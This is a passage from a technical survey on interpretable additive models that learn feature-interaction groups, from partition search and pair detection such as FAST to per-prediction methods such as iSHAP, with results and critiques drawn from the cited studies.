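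Their largest example has records of 120,969 borrowers, with separate counts of payments 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days late. An additive model with only the weak constraints gave these contributions to the log-odds of default:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Under this model, a borrower with one payment of each kind scores 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the shortest delay had lasted another month, the borrower would have two payments in the middle category and a score of 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. The borrower therefore gets a better score by paying later. With all three counts in one component, the scores are 3.1 and 3.2, which is the right order.

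But the grouped component only narrowly meets the requirement. Replacing a 30–59-day delay with a 60–89-day one never changes its score by more than 0.1, whereas in the additive model the first such delay contributed 0.8 or 1.4, depending on its length. The penalties removed the wrong ordering, but also most of the distinction between the two categories.

None of this affected accuracy much. The AUC was 79.5% for the full network, 79.8% for an unconstrained NAM and 80.2% for the grouped model. On data about 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida, the three models were within 0.1 percentage points. The weakly constrained additive model scored two felonies at 0.37 and one felony plus one misdemeanour at 0.50 on that data, whereas the grouped model scored them at 0.54 and 0.53. A third dataset, with 299 heart-failure patients, needed no groups because the ordered features were all 0 or 1. The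 constraints still helped there, because the unconstrained NAM had predicted better survival for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes.

Under the accuracy criterion, the features in the first two datasets would have been modeled separately, because a NAM performs as well as a full network. Chen and Ye grouped them anyway, based on their knowledge of lending and justice. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) uses the same architecture on credit data, with one component for three features and six single-feature curves. The model's AUC was about 80%, similar to a full network's, although each component had only two hidden units.

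### Searching over partitions

Pairwise tests never compare the candidate partitions themselves. Pan and Zhu do so directly. For each partition they fit a sum of one function per group, and then choose the partition that minimizes

average squared error + λ‖f‖² + μ Σ c^|u|

The second term penalizes rough functions. In the third, |u| is the number of features in group u, and μ and c are constants. The functions are fit by kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new case and the training cases. Similarity is calculated separately within each group.

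The third term is needed because a coarse partition can fit the data as well as the finest valid partition, which Pan and Zhu call intrinsic. Its form comes from a measure of how rich a class of functions is, namely the number of functions needed so that every function in the class, up to a given size, is close to one of them. A known upper bound on the logarithm of this number grows exponentially with the number of features, so larger groups receive disproportionately larger penalties. With six features and c = 4, the penalty is 24 for six single-feature groups, 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 for groups of one, two and three, and 4,096 for a single group of six. At c = 1, however, every group adds the same amount whatever its size, so the penalty favours merging groups.

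Pan and Zhu prove that, with a suitable μ, the probability of choosing the finest valid partition approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. A partition that separates interacting features leaves an error that more data cannot remove. A coarser valid partition fits as well as the finest one in the limit but has a higher penalty. The theorem does not provide a way to find a suitable μ for a given dataset, so in practice Pan and Zhu select μ and c by prediction error on validation data.

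They tested the method on five functions of six features, with 100 simulated datasets each and very little noise. Six features have 203 partitions, few enough to fit them all. They also tried a faster stepwise search that starts with all features in one group. It goes through the features one by one, moves each into a group of its own or into an existing group, and keeps the move if the penalized error falls. The table gives the number of datasets in which each search found the correct partition:

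| Correct groups | All partitions, best μ and c | All partitions, μ and c from validation data | Stepwise search, best μ and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single features | 100 | 59 | 99 |
| {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₄, x₅, x₆} | 97 | 89 | 70 |
| {x₁, x₃}, {x₂}, {x₄, x₅, x₆} | 97 | 89 | 65 |
| {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄}, {x₅, x₆} | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| One group of six | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first and third columns are optimistic, because choosing the best constants requires knowing the answer. In the second column, the results were worst for the purely additive function. All 203 partitions are valid for that function, so validation error may hardly distinguish between them.

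The stepwise search almost never found the three pairs. Pan and Zhu suggest that a greedy search may never visit the right partition. Its starting point probably contributes, because when every feature has a partner, removing any one from the full group separates an interacting pair. That increases the error, so the search makes the move only if a large drop in the penalty offsets the increase. The perfect score for one group of six is weak evidence that the search works, since the search starts there and the best c was 1.

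This weakness affects the real example, the Boston housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. Thirteen features can be partitioned in more than 27 million ways, so only the stepwise search was practical. It returned six pairs and one single feature, a structure closely resembling the one it failed to find in 99 of 100 simulations. One of the pairs is the crime rate and the number of rooms. House values generally rise with the number of rooms, but where crime is low, the fitted values are higher for small houses of four or five rooms. The single feature is the share of land used for non-retail business. House values fall as this share increases to about 8%, then rise.

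Pan and Zhu do not report how accurate the housing model is compared with an ungrouped one. A reviewer of the paper objected to the lack of baselines, called the experiments thin and pointed out that the exhaustive search scales poorly.

Comparing whole partitions measures the combined effect of separating two groups, so it accounts for many weak interactions between them that pairwise tests could miss individually. A single weak interaction does not force two large groups to merge if the penalty outweighs the gain in fit. However, there are far more partitions to compare than pairs to test.

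### Sampling partitions

Gardner, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering and Exploiting Additive Structure for Bayesian Optimization*, sample plausible partitions instead of fitting every one. Bayesian optimization searches for the minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, such as the error of a large network for given training settings. It fits a model to the evaluations made so far and uses that model to choose where to evaluate next. If the settings fall into additive groups, the search can treat each group separately, which is much easier than searching over all the settings together.

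The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each partition, it gives the probability of the observed data, known as the evidence. The sampler then moves from partition to partition:

1. Decide at random whether to split a group or merge two.
2. Choose the group or groups at random, and if splitting, choose the division at random too.
3. Calculate the evidence for the new partition P′ and compare it with that for the current partition P.
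4. Accept the new partition with probability min(1, r), where

r = [evidence(P′) × q(P′ → P)] / [evidence(P) × q(P → P′)]

Here q is the probability of proposing the move in the given direction. The sampler usually accepts a better partition and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape local optima. Unlike Pan and Zhu's stepwise search, it can also move a pair of features out of a larger group in one step.

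Gardner and colleagues drew ten-feature functions with random partitions and gave the sampler 50 observations of each. In eight of ten runs, the sampler visited the true partition after fitting at most about 200 of the 115,975 possible partitions. Picking partitions at random and keeping the best did much worse. The functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the sampler assumes, which favoured the sampler. Visiting the true partition is also easier than identifying it as the answer.

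Optimization does not require choosing a single partition. At each step, the method samples 50 partitions and averages their predictions. Gardner and colleagues used it to fit nine physical constants in a cosmological simulation to astronomical data, where lower scores mean a better fit. The constants supplied with the software scored 23.7, and those found by the method scored 22.17. The method also reached the best score obtained with random partitions about 1.4 times as fast as random partitions did.

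A wrong partition can be more useful than the right one. In one benchmark, models using the sampled partitions did better in the first 50 steps than a model that knew the true groups. Gardner and colleagues explain that some of the true groups were large and therefore hard to search, while the sampled partitions were wrong but simpler. *Batched High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Structural Kernel Learning* (2017), which samples partitions by a related method, also notes that an incorrect decomposition may give better results, and finds that the learned partitions become more accurate with more data.

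*Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?* (2023) goes further and does not learn the structure at all. It draws random sets of feature pairs that form no cycles, and it outperformed the previous best methods on a broad set of benchmarks. Success in optimization is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true groups. Someone who wants to interpret the components needs the true groups, which a random decomposition does not provide.

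### Building groups by merging

Deronzier, López-Lopera and colleagues (2024), in *Block-Additive Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints*, search for groups while requiring that the prediction never falls as certain features rise. They represent each component by its values on a grid and interpolate between them. Checking the order of neighbouring grid values is then enough to guarantee monotonicity everywhere, a guarantee that Chen and Ye's penalties cannot provide.

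Small groups matter because the number of grid values in a group grows exponentially with its size. With six grid points per feature, a model that splits 120 features into 60 pairs has 60 × 36 = 2,160 values to estimate, while a model with all 120 features in a single group has 6¹²⁰.

Their algorithm, MaxMod, starts with no features. At each step it adds a feature, refines the grid of one already in the model, or merges two groups. It gives priority to steps that change the predictions a lot, leave a small error and add few grid values. No step splits a group, so a wrong merge is permanent.

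Deronzier and colleagues tested MaxMod on the function

2x₁x₃ + sin(x₂x₄) + arctan(3x₅ + 5x₆)

and added 20 features with no effect. With only 42 observations, it had found the groups {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₄} and {x₅, x₆} by the eleventh step in all ten repetitions. After the twelfth it began to add irrelevant features, so the result depends on stopping in time. They had also tuned the balance between the criteria on a range of test functions, choosing the setting that recovered the groups best.

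They then applied MaxMod to simulations of coastal flooding near La Rochelle, France, in an area that a storm flooded in 2010. Five features describe the tide and the storm surge, and the outcome is the logarithm of the flooded area. Trained on 70 simulations, MaxMod grouped the height of the tide with the height of the surge, which makes physical sense because the two add up to the sea level. A standard sensitivity analysis of all 200 simulations also found this interaction, along with one between the height of the tide and the timing of the surge. MaxMod had difficulty detecting the second interaction from 70 simulations. The sensitivity analysis was also unreliable with so few. Over 20 random selections of 70 simulations, its estimate for the interaction between tide height and surge height ranged from 2% to 15%.

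## Models with overlapping feature groups

A model with overlapping groups lets a feature appear in more than one component, which avoids the large merged components of a partition. A limit on the interaction order, often two or three, keeps the components small. The difficulty is choosing which sets of features to include. Thirty features have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 142,506 sets of five, and a model with a component for every set would be slow to train and too large to read.

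### Pairwise additive models

In their pairwise additive model of 2013, Lou and colleagues choose pairs that explain what the single-feature components leave over. Ideally, the algorithm would add the best pair, refit the whole model and repeat. That takes too long with many features, so they use a shorter procedure:

1. Fit an additive model with single-feature components only, and fix these components.
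2. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the model's predictions.
3. Score every pair by how much of the residuals a very crude model of the two features can explain.
4. Keep the pairs with the best scores and fit a component for each to the residuals.

The scoring method in step 3 is called FAST. It cuts the range of each feature once, which sorts the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the best. The squared error falls by the sum, over the quadrants, of

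(number of cases) × (average residual)²

Suppose each quadrant holds 100 cases and the average residuals are 2, −2, −2 and 2. The error then falls by 4 × 100 × 2² = 1,600. Without a joint effect, the averages would usually be close to zero, because step 1 has already removed the effect of each feature alone.

FAST stores running totals, so it doesn't have to go through the data again for each combination of cuts. Lou and colleagues tried it on 10,000 cases from the ten-feature synthetic function that Sorokina and colleagues had used. FAST ranked all 45 pairs in under a second, while Additive Groves took almost a week. It ranked ten of the eleven interacting pairs highest and missed only the weak interaction between x₈ and x₁₀. The ranking gets harder with more features. With 100 features and many interactions, FAST needed about a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1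 is a perfect ranking.

Because FAST averages over large quadrants, it can overlook an interaction that changes sign many times, like a fine checkerboard. It also gives a score of zero to every pair in the function (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2). No pair component could improve a pairwise model's predictions in that case, but a search for triples could not start from FAST's list of pairs.

A false pair does less damage here than in a partition, because it adds one heat map instead of merging two groups, and fitting may shrink its weight. Lou and colleagues tested this by giving the irrelevant feature x₆ a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. FAST selected the false pair (x₂, x₆) along with the true pair (x₁, x₂), but the false pair's weight fell quickly during fitting.

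On five regression datasets, adding pairs of features to the additive model reduced its error by 16% on average, compared with 17% for random forests, which have no limit on interactions. On five classification datasets, the reductions were 19% for pairs and 21% for random forests. Much of the average gain from pairs comes from one dataset in each group. In regression, pairs halved the error on a telecommunications problem called Pole, and without it the average reduction would be only about 7%. In classification, pairs reduced the error on letter recognition from 17.8% to 8.6%, but on a physics dataset only from 28.8% to 28.2%.

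Careful selection matters most when there are many pairs to choose from. The model for Pole could include 1,000 of about 1,100 possible pairs, and choosing them at random worked nearly as well as using FAST (an error of 11.4 compared with 10.6). Gisette, a handwriting dataset, has 5,000 features and therefore 12.5 million pairs. Adding 1,000 random pairs reduced the error on Gisette from 3.95% to 3.53%, while adding 1,000 chosen by FAST reduced it to 2.91%.

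### Limiting the order inside a neural network

An ordinary neural network mixes separate interactions. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, trained networks with four hidden layers on the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. With the usual penalties on large weights, most units in the first layer used the features of only one product. From the second layer on, nearly all the units that had learned either product mixed the two. The network can still predict accurately, but it can't be separated into a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₃ and x₄.

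Their method divides the network into blocks, 20 in the experiments. Each block is a small network of its own, and the model adds up the blocks' outputs. Between every feature and every block is a gate, a number close to 0 or 1 that determines whether the block receives the feature. Training adjusts the gates together with the weights. The number of open gates in a block, k, is its estimated interaction order, and the training error includes the penalty

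max(largest k − K, 0) + λ × (average k over the blocks in use)

The first term is zero when no block has more than K features. The second term decreases as blocks get smaller, even below that limit. With K = 2 and three blocks that have 4, 2 and 1 open gates, the penalty is 2 + 7λ/3, and closing two gates of the first block reduces it to 5λ/3.

Training has two phases. The first continues until every block is within the limit and the largest order has stopped changing. The second fixes the gates, drops the penalty and trains the weights again from new starting values. On x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, this procedure separated the two products.

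Blocks can share features. One model of hospital readmissions, trained with K = 2, consisted of six curves and four heat maps. Albumin, a blood protein, appeared in two of the heat maps, once with urea nitrogen and once with magnesium. To keep both pairs together, a partition would have had to put all three measurements in one component.

Tsang and colleagues stress that their method trains a single model instead of one per interaction. However, λ has to be tuned, and finding the best K means retraining for each value. They also acknowledge that training may settle on the wrong interactions. In the published NIPS reviews of *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), one reviewer objected that the number of open gates is only an upper bound on the interaction order, because a block that receives two features may simply add a function of one to a function of the other. The same reviewer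 found the synthetic test too simple to show that the gates select the right features in general.

### Building up from pairs to larger sets

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, choose the components before they train the final model:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Use it to score single features, then pairs, then triples, up to a chosen order. The score extends ArchDetect's squared mixed difference to larger sets and averages it over the validation cases.
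3. Score a larger set only if more than half of its subsets with one feature fewer have passed a threshold.
4. Train an additive model with a small network for each set that passed.

Step 3 makes the search practical, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Enouen and Liu's rule requires only two of the three pairs in a possible three-way interaction to pass. All three pairs must interact if the three-way interaction is real, so the looser rule allows for one mistake in detection.

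Because the score squares effects, the search can reach a triple whose pair effects average to zero. For independent features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, any function is a sum of products of features, each with a coefficient. Enouen and Liu prove that the ideal score of a set is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that contain it. In 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄, for example, the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 9, x₁ and x₄ score 1, and x₂ and x₄ score 0. The three pairs inside x₁x₂x₃ all pass, so the search goes on to the triple. It also keeps those pairs, although the function needs no separate component for them. The proof assumes exact averages over many contexts, whereas the practical score uses the two contexts from ArchDetect.

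The resulting models can be much smaller than a model with every pair. On intensive-care data with 30 features, the version limited to pairs had 45 of the 465 possible components. Enouen and Liu also sped up training by computing all the small networks at once, as one large network with most connections missing. For a model of California house prices with all pairs, this cut training time from 89 minutes to 6.

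It is also possible to include every combination without selecting any. In *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022), Kim, Choi and Kim give each feature one network, which outputs a list of numbers instead of a single one. The component for a pair multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes a weighted sum. The model doesn't have to go through the pairs one by one, because for any numbers r₁, r₂, …

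sum over all pairs of rᵢrⱼ = [(sum of all r)² − sum of all r²] / 2

With the values 1, 2 and 3, the right side is (36 − 14)/2 = 11, which equals 2 + 3 + 6. A similar formula covers triples and larger sets. Sixteen networks are therefore enough for all 120 pairs and 560 triples of 16 features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these interactions may be noise that worsens the predictions.

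### How accuracy changes with the order

Three datasets appear in all three studies. One records hourly or daily bike hire, one gives house prices in California, and MIMIC-III contains intensive-care records. The studies use different measures and different versions of the data, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Data and measure | Study | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Highest order tried | Full network |
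|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike hire, error | Tsang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.240 (order 4) | 0.22 |
| Bike hire, squared error | Enouen and Liu | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 (order 5) | 0.374 |
| Bike hire, R² | Kim and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.952 (order 4) | 0.925 |
| House prices, error | Tsang and colleagues | 0.506 | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.43 (order 4) | 0.445 |
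| House prices, squared error | Enouen and Liu | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 (order 5) | 0.283 |
| House prices, R² | Kim and colleagues | 0.744 | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.805 (order 4) | 0.787 |
| MIMIC-III readmissions, AUC | Tsang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.76 | not tried | 0.77 (order 6) | 0.771 |
| MIMIC-III deaths, AUC | Enouen and Liu | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 (order 5) | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III deaths, AUC | Kim and colleagues | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.824 (order 4) | 0.792 |

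R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, so higher is better for R² and AUC.

In most rows, moving from single features to pairs brings the largest gain. In the first row, it closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the additive model and the full network. Lou and colleagues' pairwise model does equally well there, with an error of 0.307. Triples close about another 15% and sets of four about 6%, though the gain from sets of four is small compared with the variation between test sets. Higher orders barely help on the clinical data. The AUC for readmissions is 0.76 at orders 2 and 4 and 0.77 at order 6, and scores vary by about 0.01 between test sets.

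The full networks are not always a reliable baseline. A reviewer for NIPS noted that Tsang and colleagues' full networks were smaller than the models they were compared with. For bike hire, Enouen and Liu's full network was barely better than the additive model, though the full networks in the other two studies were much better than it. Enouen and Liu's network was probably a poor fit, so beating it is weak evidence that a model is good.

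Enouen and Liu found that a single pair of features, the hour and whether it was a working day, explained more than half of the variance in bike hire. On working days, demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on other days it stays steady through the afternoon. The heat map for this pair and a curve for temperature together explained 84% of the variance.

More interactions can also make predictions worse. On data about household appliances' energy use, the squared error of Enouen and Liu's models rose from 0.718 with single features to 0.763 with pairs and 0.808 with triples, while the full network had an error of 0.945. They attribute this to a growing generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A larger component can fit more of the noise in the training data.

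Enouen and Liu explain the gap with the functional ANOVA. For independent features, the error of a model is the sum of its errors on the separate effects. Leaving out an effect adds its variance to the total, while including it adds the error made in estimating it. Including an effect therefore helps only if its estimation error is smaller than its variance. Suppose we divide each feature into ten intervals and estimate the effect by the average outcome in each cell. On a fine enough grid, this beats ignoring the effect only if the number of cases per cell exceeds the noise variance divided by the variance of the effect. If the noise variance is four times the variance of the effect, a pair needs more than 400 cases, a triple 4,000 and a set of five 400,000. They also argue that effects of higher order tend to be weaker, which raises the requirement further.

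The remaining results fit this account. Accuracy improved with each increase in order on two large datasets, one for predicting the release years of 515,345 songs and one with 11 million simulated particle collisions. The full network still did better than the order-5 model on both, which Enouen and Liu take as a sign of interactions among more than five features.

The gain from higher orders also depends on the kind of component. When Enouen and Liu replaced the small networks with differentiable decision trees, adding triples reduced the squared error on California house prices from 0.222 to 0.175, or 21%, compared with 8% for the networks. One of the triples they examined combines latitude, longitude and population, and they suggest that smooth networks miss fine local differences within cities such as Los Angeles.

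For images, the useful order can be far higher. Tsang and colleagues trained their method to tell cats from deer using 3,072 pixel values. The AUC was 0.829 for an additive model, 0.849 at order 10 and 0.860 at order 20, the same as for the full network. But a person can't plot a component with 20 pixel values.

### Selecting interactions with a foundation model

FAST finds interactions using only the dataset at hand, which may be small. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from TabPFN, a neural network already trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a new dataset as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

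For each case, an explanation method called SPEX hides combinations of features from TabPFN and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a short formula to these changes to find sets of features that act together. Jia and colleagues count how often each set appears across the cases and give the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine, a tree-based additive model that builds on Lou and colleagues' work. Unlike FAST, this method can select sets of three or more features.

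They tested it on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and ten features. Besides FAST, they compared it with RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules in a set of decision trees. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where lower is better:

| Interactions in the model | Regression: TabPFN, FAST, RuleFit | Classification: TabPFN, FAST, RuleFit |
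|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82, 3.56, 6.71 | 2.80, 4.05, 4.91 |
| 4 | 3.62, 4.18, 5.21 | 3.64, 3.82, 4.68 |
| 6 | 3.27, 4.68, 5.15 | 4.00, 3.66, 4.16 |
| 8 | 4.23, 4.91, 4.71 | 3.59, 3.77, 4.00 |

The regression ranks use the average absolute error, and the classification ranks use the AUC. The advantage is clearest when the model may include only one interaction. It shrinks as more interactions are allowed, and in classification FAST ranks better at five and six interactions. This is partly because nine features have only 36 pairs, so any method that picks eight pairs will probably include the important ones.

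Seven of the nine methods were variants of Jia and colleagues' own, and ranks do not show how large the differences are. In their case study, which predicts the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s from seven features, the average errors with ten interactions each were 536 for the new method, 540 for FAST and 546 for RuleFit.

One of the interactions selected for the cars combines latitude, longitude and whether the car is a sport model. FAST had chosen all three pairs of these features but cannot combine them into a triple. Jia and colleagues support the triple with median prices in four regions. From these medians, we calculate that the mixed difference of latitude and longitude is −$100 for sport models and $510 for the others. The three-way difference of about $610 is not much larger than the average error of a single prediction, so it is modest evidence for a real interaction.

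The method inherits TabPFN's mistakes, and explaining every case takes a lot of computation on large datasets. Jia and colleagues also judge the selected interactions mainly by how well the final model predicts, whereas Gao and Sun's replication method tests the interactions themselves. A list that predicts well may still contain false interactions, particularly if the fitting can shrink the useless ones.

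### Learning the choice during training

With thousands of features, even scoring every pair takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) fix the number of components in advance and select the features for each one during training. A model might have 500 networks with one input and 500 with two.

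At first, each input is a weighted average of all the features, for example 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃. Training adjusts these weights along with the networks. Over the first 4,000 steps, the method gradually forces the weights towards 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest. It then fixes the chosen features and keeps training the networks. For 500 features, a neural additive model with every pair has about 850 million parameters, while the version with 500 components of each size has 7.5 million.

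Kishimoto and colleagues tested this on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. The table shows the accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the better of an unrestricted neural network and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees:

| Data (number of features) | NAM with all features | 500 single features and 500 pairs | Best unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity (561) | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
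| Spoken letters (617) | 95.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Clothing images (784) | 86.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Epsilon (2,000) | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Guillermo (4,296) | 77.1 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Gisette (5,000) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

Pairs helped most on the clothing images and on Guillermo, a dataset from a machine-learning competition. On Guillermo the model also beat two earlier pairwise methods, which scored 78.3% and 78.6%. On Epsilon and Gisette, plain logistic regression was the most accurate model, so there is little for pairs to explain in those datasets. A variant that shares one set of basis functions among all components did better on Gisette, with 97.6%.

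Learning the selection during training worked better than choosing features beforehand by how much each one alone reveals about the outcome. With only 50 single features, the clothing model was 82% accurate with learned selection and 57% accurate with features chosen beforehand. Guillermo was an exception, with 75% for learned selection and 77% for features chosen beforehand.

The method does not test whether the two features in a component interact. A network with two inputs can also add two separate curves, one for each feature, so a chosen pair may not interact. The method also offers little advantage below about 100 features, where a model can include every pair and discard the useless ones later.

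## Groups chosen separately for each prediction

The models in the last two sections use the same groups for every case. This suits tables, because a column means the same thing in every row. If age and dose interact, the group {age, dose} is equally useful for every patient. Positions in an image or a sentence have no fixed meaning. The same patch may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in another, and the third and fourth words may be "not bad" in one review and "film was" in another.

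A single partition for all inputs must group two positions if they interact in any input. Over thousands of photographs, nearly every patch interacts with its neighbours in some of them, so the groups would merge until one contained the whole image. With separate groups for each prediction, "not" and "bad" can share a group wherever they appear in a sentence, and the other words can have their own scores.

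Some methods choose such groups to explain an existing model. Others build the groups into the model, which uses them to make predictions.

### Scoring a group against a baseline

ArchDetect, the detector described earlier, finds the groups behind a prediction but not what each group contributes. For that, Tsang and colleagues designed a companion method, ArchAttribute (2020). The score of a group is

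φ(group) = f(group at its actual values, the rest at baseline) − f(baseline)

In the earlier sentiment example, the scores were 1.0 for "not bad", −2.0 for "bad" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and 0 for two blanks. The group {not, bad} gets 1.0. If each word had its own group, "not" would get −0.5 and "bad" would get −2.0. These add up to −2.5, and the gap of 3.5 between that sum and the model's output of 1.0 is the mixed difference.

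If f is a sum of one function per group, switching a group from baseline to actual values changes only that group's function. Each group's score is this change, so the scores add up to f(actual) − f(baseline), a property called completeness. For x₁x₂ + x₃ with actual values 2, 3 and 4 and a baseline of zero, {x₁, x₂} gets 6, {x₃} gets 4, and the total is 10. The function has to split this way only on inputs where each feature has either its actual or its baseline value, which is a much weaker condition than splitting everywhere.

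ArchAttribute's score also has the sign a reader would expect. If "bad" and "awful" each lower the output by 2 and together lower it by 3, ArchAttribute gives the pair −3, while their mixed difference is +1.

A group's score can be misleading if the group leaves out a word that interacts with the words in it. For the phrase "not very bad", Tsang and colleagues score {very, bad} with "not" blanked out, to isolate the contribution of those two words. That contribution is negative, as it should be for "very bad" alone, but the reviewer wrote "not very bad". The scores add up to the prediction only if all three words are in one group.

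### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among individual features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data, minus the model's overall average output. If features are added to S one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in v when it is added.

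In "not bad", blanks stand in for missing words. Adding "not" first changes the score by −0.5, and adding it second changes the score by 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. The value for "bad" is the average of −2.0 and 1.5, or −0.25. The two values add up to 1.0, the score of the full phrase. Each includes the word's own effect plus 1.75, half of the mixed difference of 3.5, but the two values alone don't show this split.

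shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a guide to a software library for these calculations, has an example from house prices. For a house in San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, latitude and longitude both have positive Shapley values. The values do not show how much of this comes from either coordinate alone and how much from the two together. Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute. As Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, in *PolySHAP*, point out, d features require 2^d evaluations, which is about a million for 20 features.

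An extension called nSHAP gives a score to every set of features. For a prediction of one day's bike hire from ten features, Xu and colleagues counted 751 non-zero scores among the 1,024 sets. Their method, iSHAP, gave two groups of interacting features for the same prediction. One combined season, humidity and temperature (the day was dry and fairly warm for winter), and the other combined the day of the week and the wind speed (it was a calm Saturday).

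### Choosing the partition for one prediction

As noted earlier, iSHAP weighs the fit of a partition against the number of pairs it groups. Written out with v, it minimizes

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2

where both sums run over the groups S and f is shifted so that its average is zero. For "not bad", separate groups leave an error of 3.5, which costs 12.25. Grouping the words removes the error and costs λ. In their simulations Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so even a weak interaction was worth a group. The right value depends on the units of the output, because the error is squared and λ is not.

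The first term checks the fit at only one point, so opposite interactions can cancel. For example, suppose the model is x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, the features are independent and average zero, and all four equal 1 for this prediction. The prediction is 0 and each feature's own v is 0, so four separate groups fit perfectly. The method would leave all four features ungrouped, although x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₃ with x₄.

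Finding the best partition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Xu and colleagues relate it to the subset sum problem, where the task is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9, the target is f(x) = 12, and each number has two features. Suppose also that grouping a number's two features adds that number to the sum, separating them adds nothing, and any other group adds far too much, except the group of all six features, which always fits exactly but has a penalty of 15λ. A partition with no error and a smaller penalty exists only if some of the numbers add up to 12. Here 3 and 9 do, so grouping the two features of each gives no error and a penalty of 2λ. Finding such a selection in a long list of numbers can take a very long time.

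iSHAP avoids most of the search by testing pairs first:

1. Draw rows from the data. In each row, replace about half of the values, chosen at random, with those of the case to be explained.
2. For each pair of features, sort the model's predictions into four batches, depending on whether the row has the case's values for both features, only the first, only the second, or neither.
3. Calculate the mixed difference of the four batch averages, and use a t-test to check whether it differs from zero.
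4. Draw an edge between the two features if it does.

Every pair uses the same predictions, so more pairs do not require more runs of the model. The search then considers only groups whose features are connected by a path of edges. If the edges link two separate sets of three features out of ten, only 25 of the 115,975 possible partitions remain. An exact version of the search tries them all. A greedy version starts with single features and repeatedly makes the merge that improves the objective most, stopping when no merge improves it.

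The t-test averages over the other features, so it can miss an interaction that changes sign. Xu and colleagues accept this risk. A missed pair can still share a group if other edges connect its features. False edges do less harm than in a fixed partition because the search does not have to group the features they connect. At the significance level they used, 0.01, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 non-interacting features would get a false edge.

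### How well iSHAP finds groups

Xu and colleagues generated random functions of 4 to 100 features, each a sum over disjoint groups, and checked whether iSHAP recovered the groups. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of reported groups that are correct with the share of correct groups that were found. iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than nSHAP on functions of up to ten features, the most that nSHAP could handle in ten minutes per explanation. On these functions, the greedy search did almost as well as the exact one.

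The pair tests reduced the running time by 53% for the greedy search and 95% for the exact search, and raised the F1 score by 47% and 20%, respectively. Without the tests, the search can merge unrelated features because the errors in their estimated values happen to offset one another.

In a further experiment with seven real datasets and five kinds of model, Xu and colleagues built each new case by taking every feature at random from one of two real cases. They predicted the model's output for the new case by adding up scores from the explanations of the two real cases. On the credit data, iSHAP's predictions had an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the other methods, which included ordinary Shapley values and nSHAP.

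This comparison favours large groups. Xu and colleagues discarded and redrew any new case that mixed values from both sources within one of iSHAP's groups, because the group's score does not apply to such a mixture. The more features iSHAP groups together, the fewer possible cases remain. If it put every feature in one group, only the two original cases would be left, and it would predict both exactly. The high R² therefore shows only that the sum of the groups' scores predicts the model's output well when every group stays intact.

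In one example, a random forest predicted survival for 1,540 hospitalized COVID-19 patients. One patient, aged 55, had hypertension and diabetes and survived, as the model predicted. The ordinary Shapley values were +28.1 percentage points for age and +7.1 for hypertension, although hypertension is a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, hypertension and diabetes in one group. Their separate effects totaled 10.2 points, and their interaction added 18.6. Xu and colleagues explain that most patients in the data were much older, and that the two conditions reduce survival less at 55. The group's score gives only the size of the joint effect, so a reader would not reach this explanation from the score alone. iSHAP took under a second, while nSHAP took half an hour.

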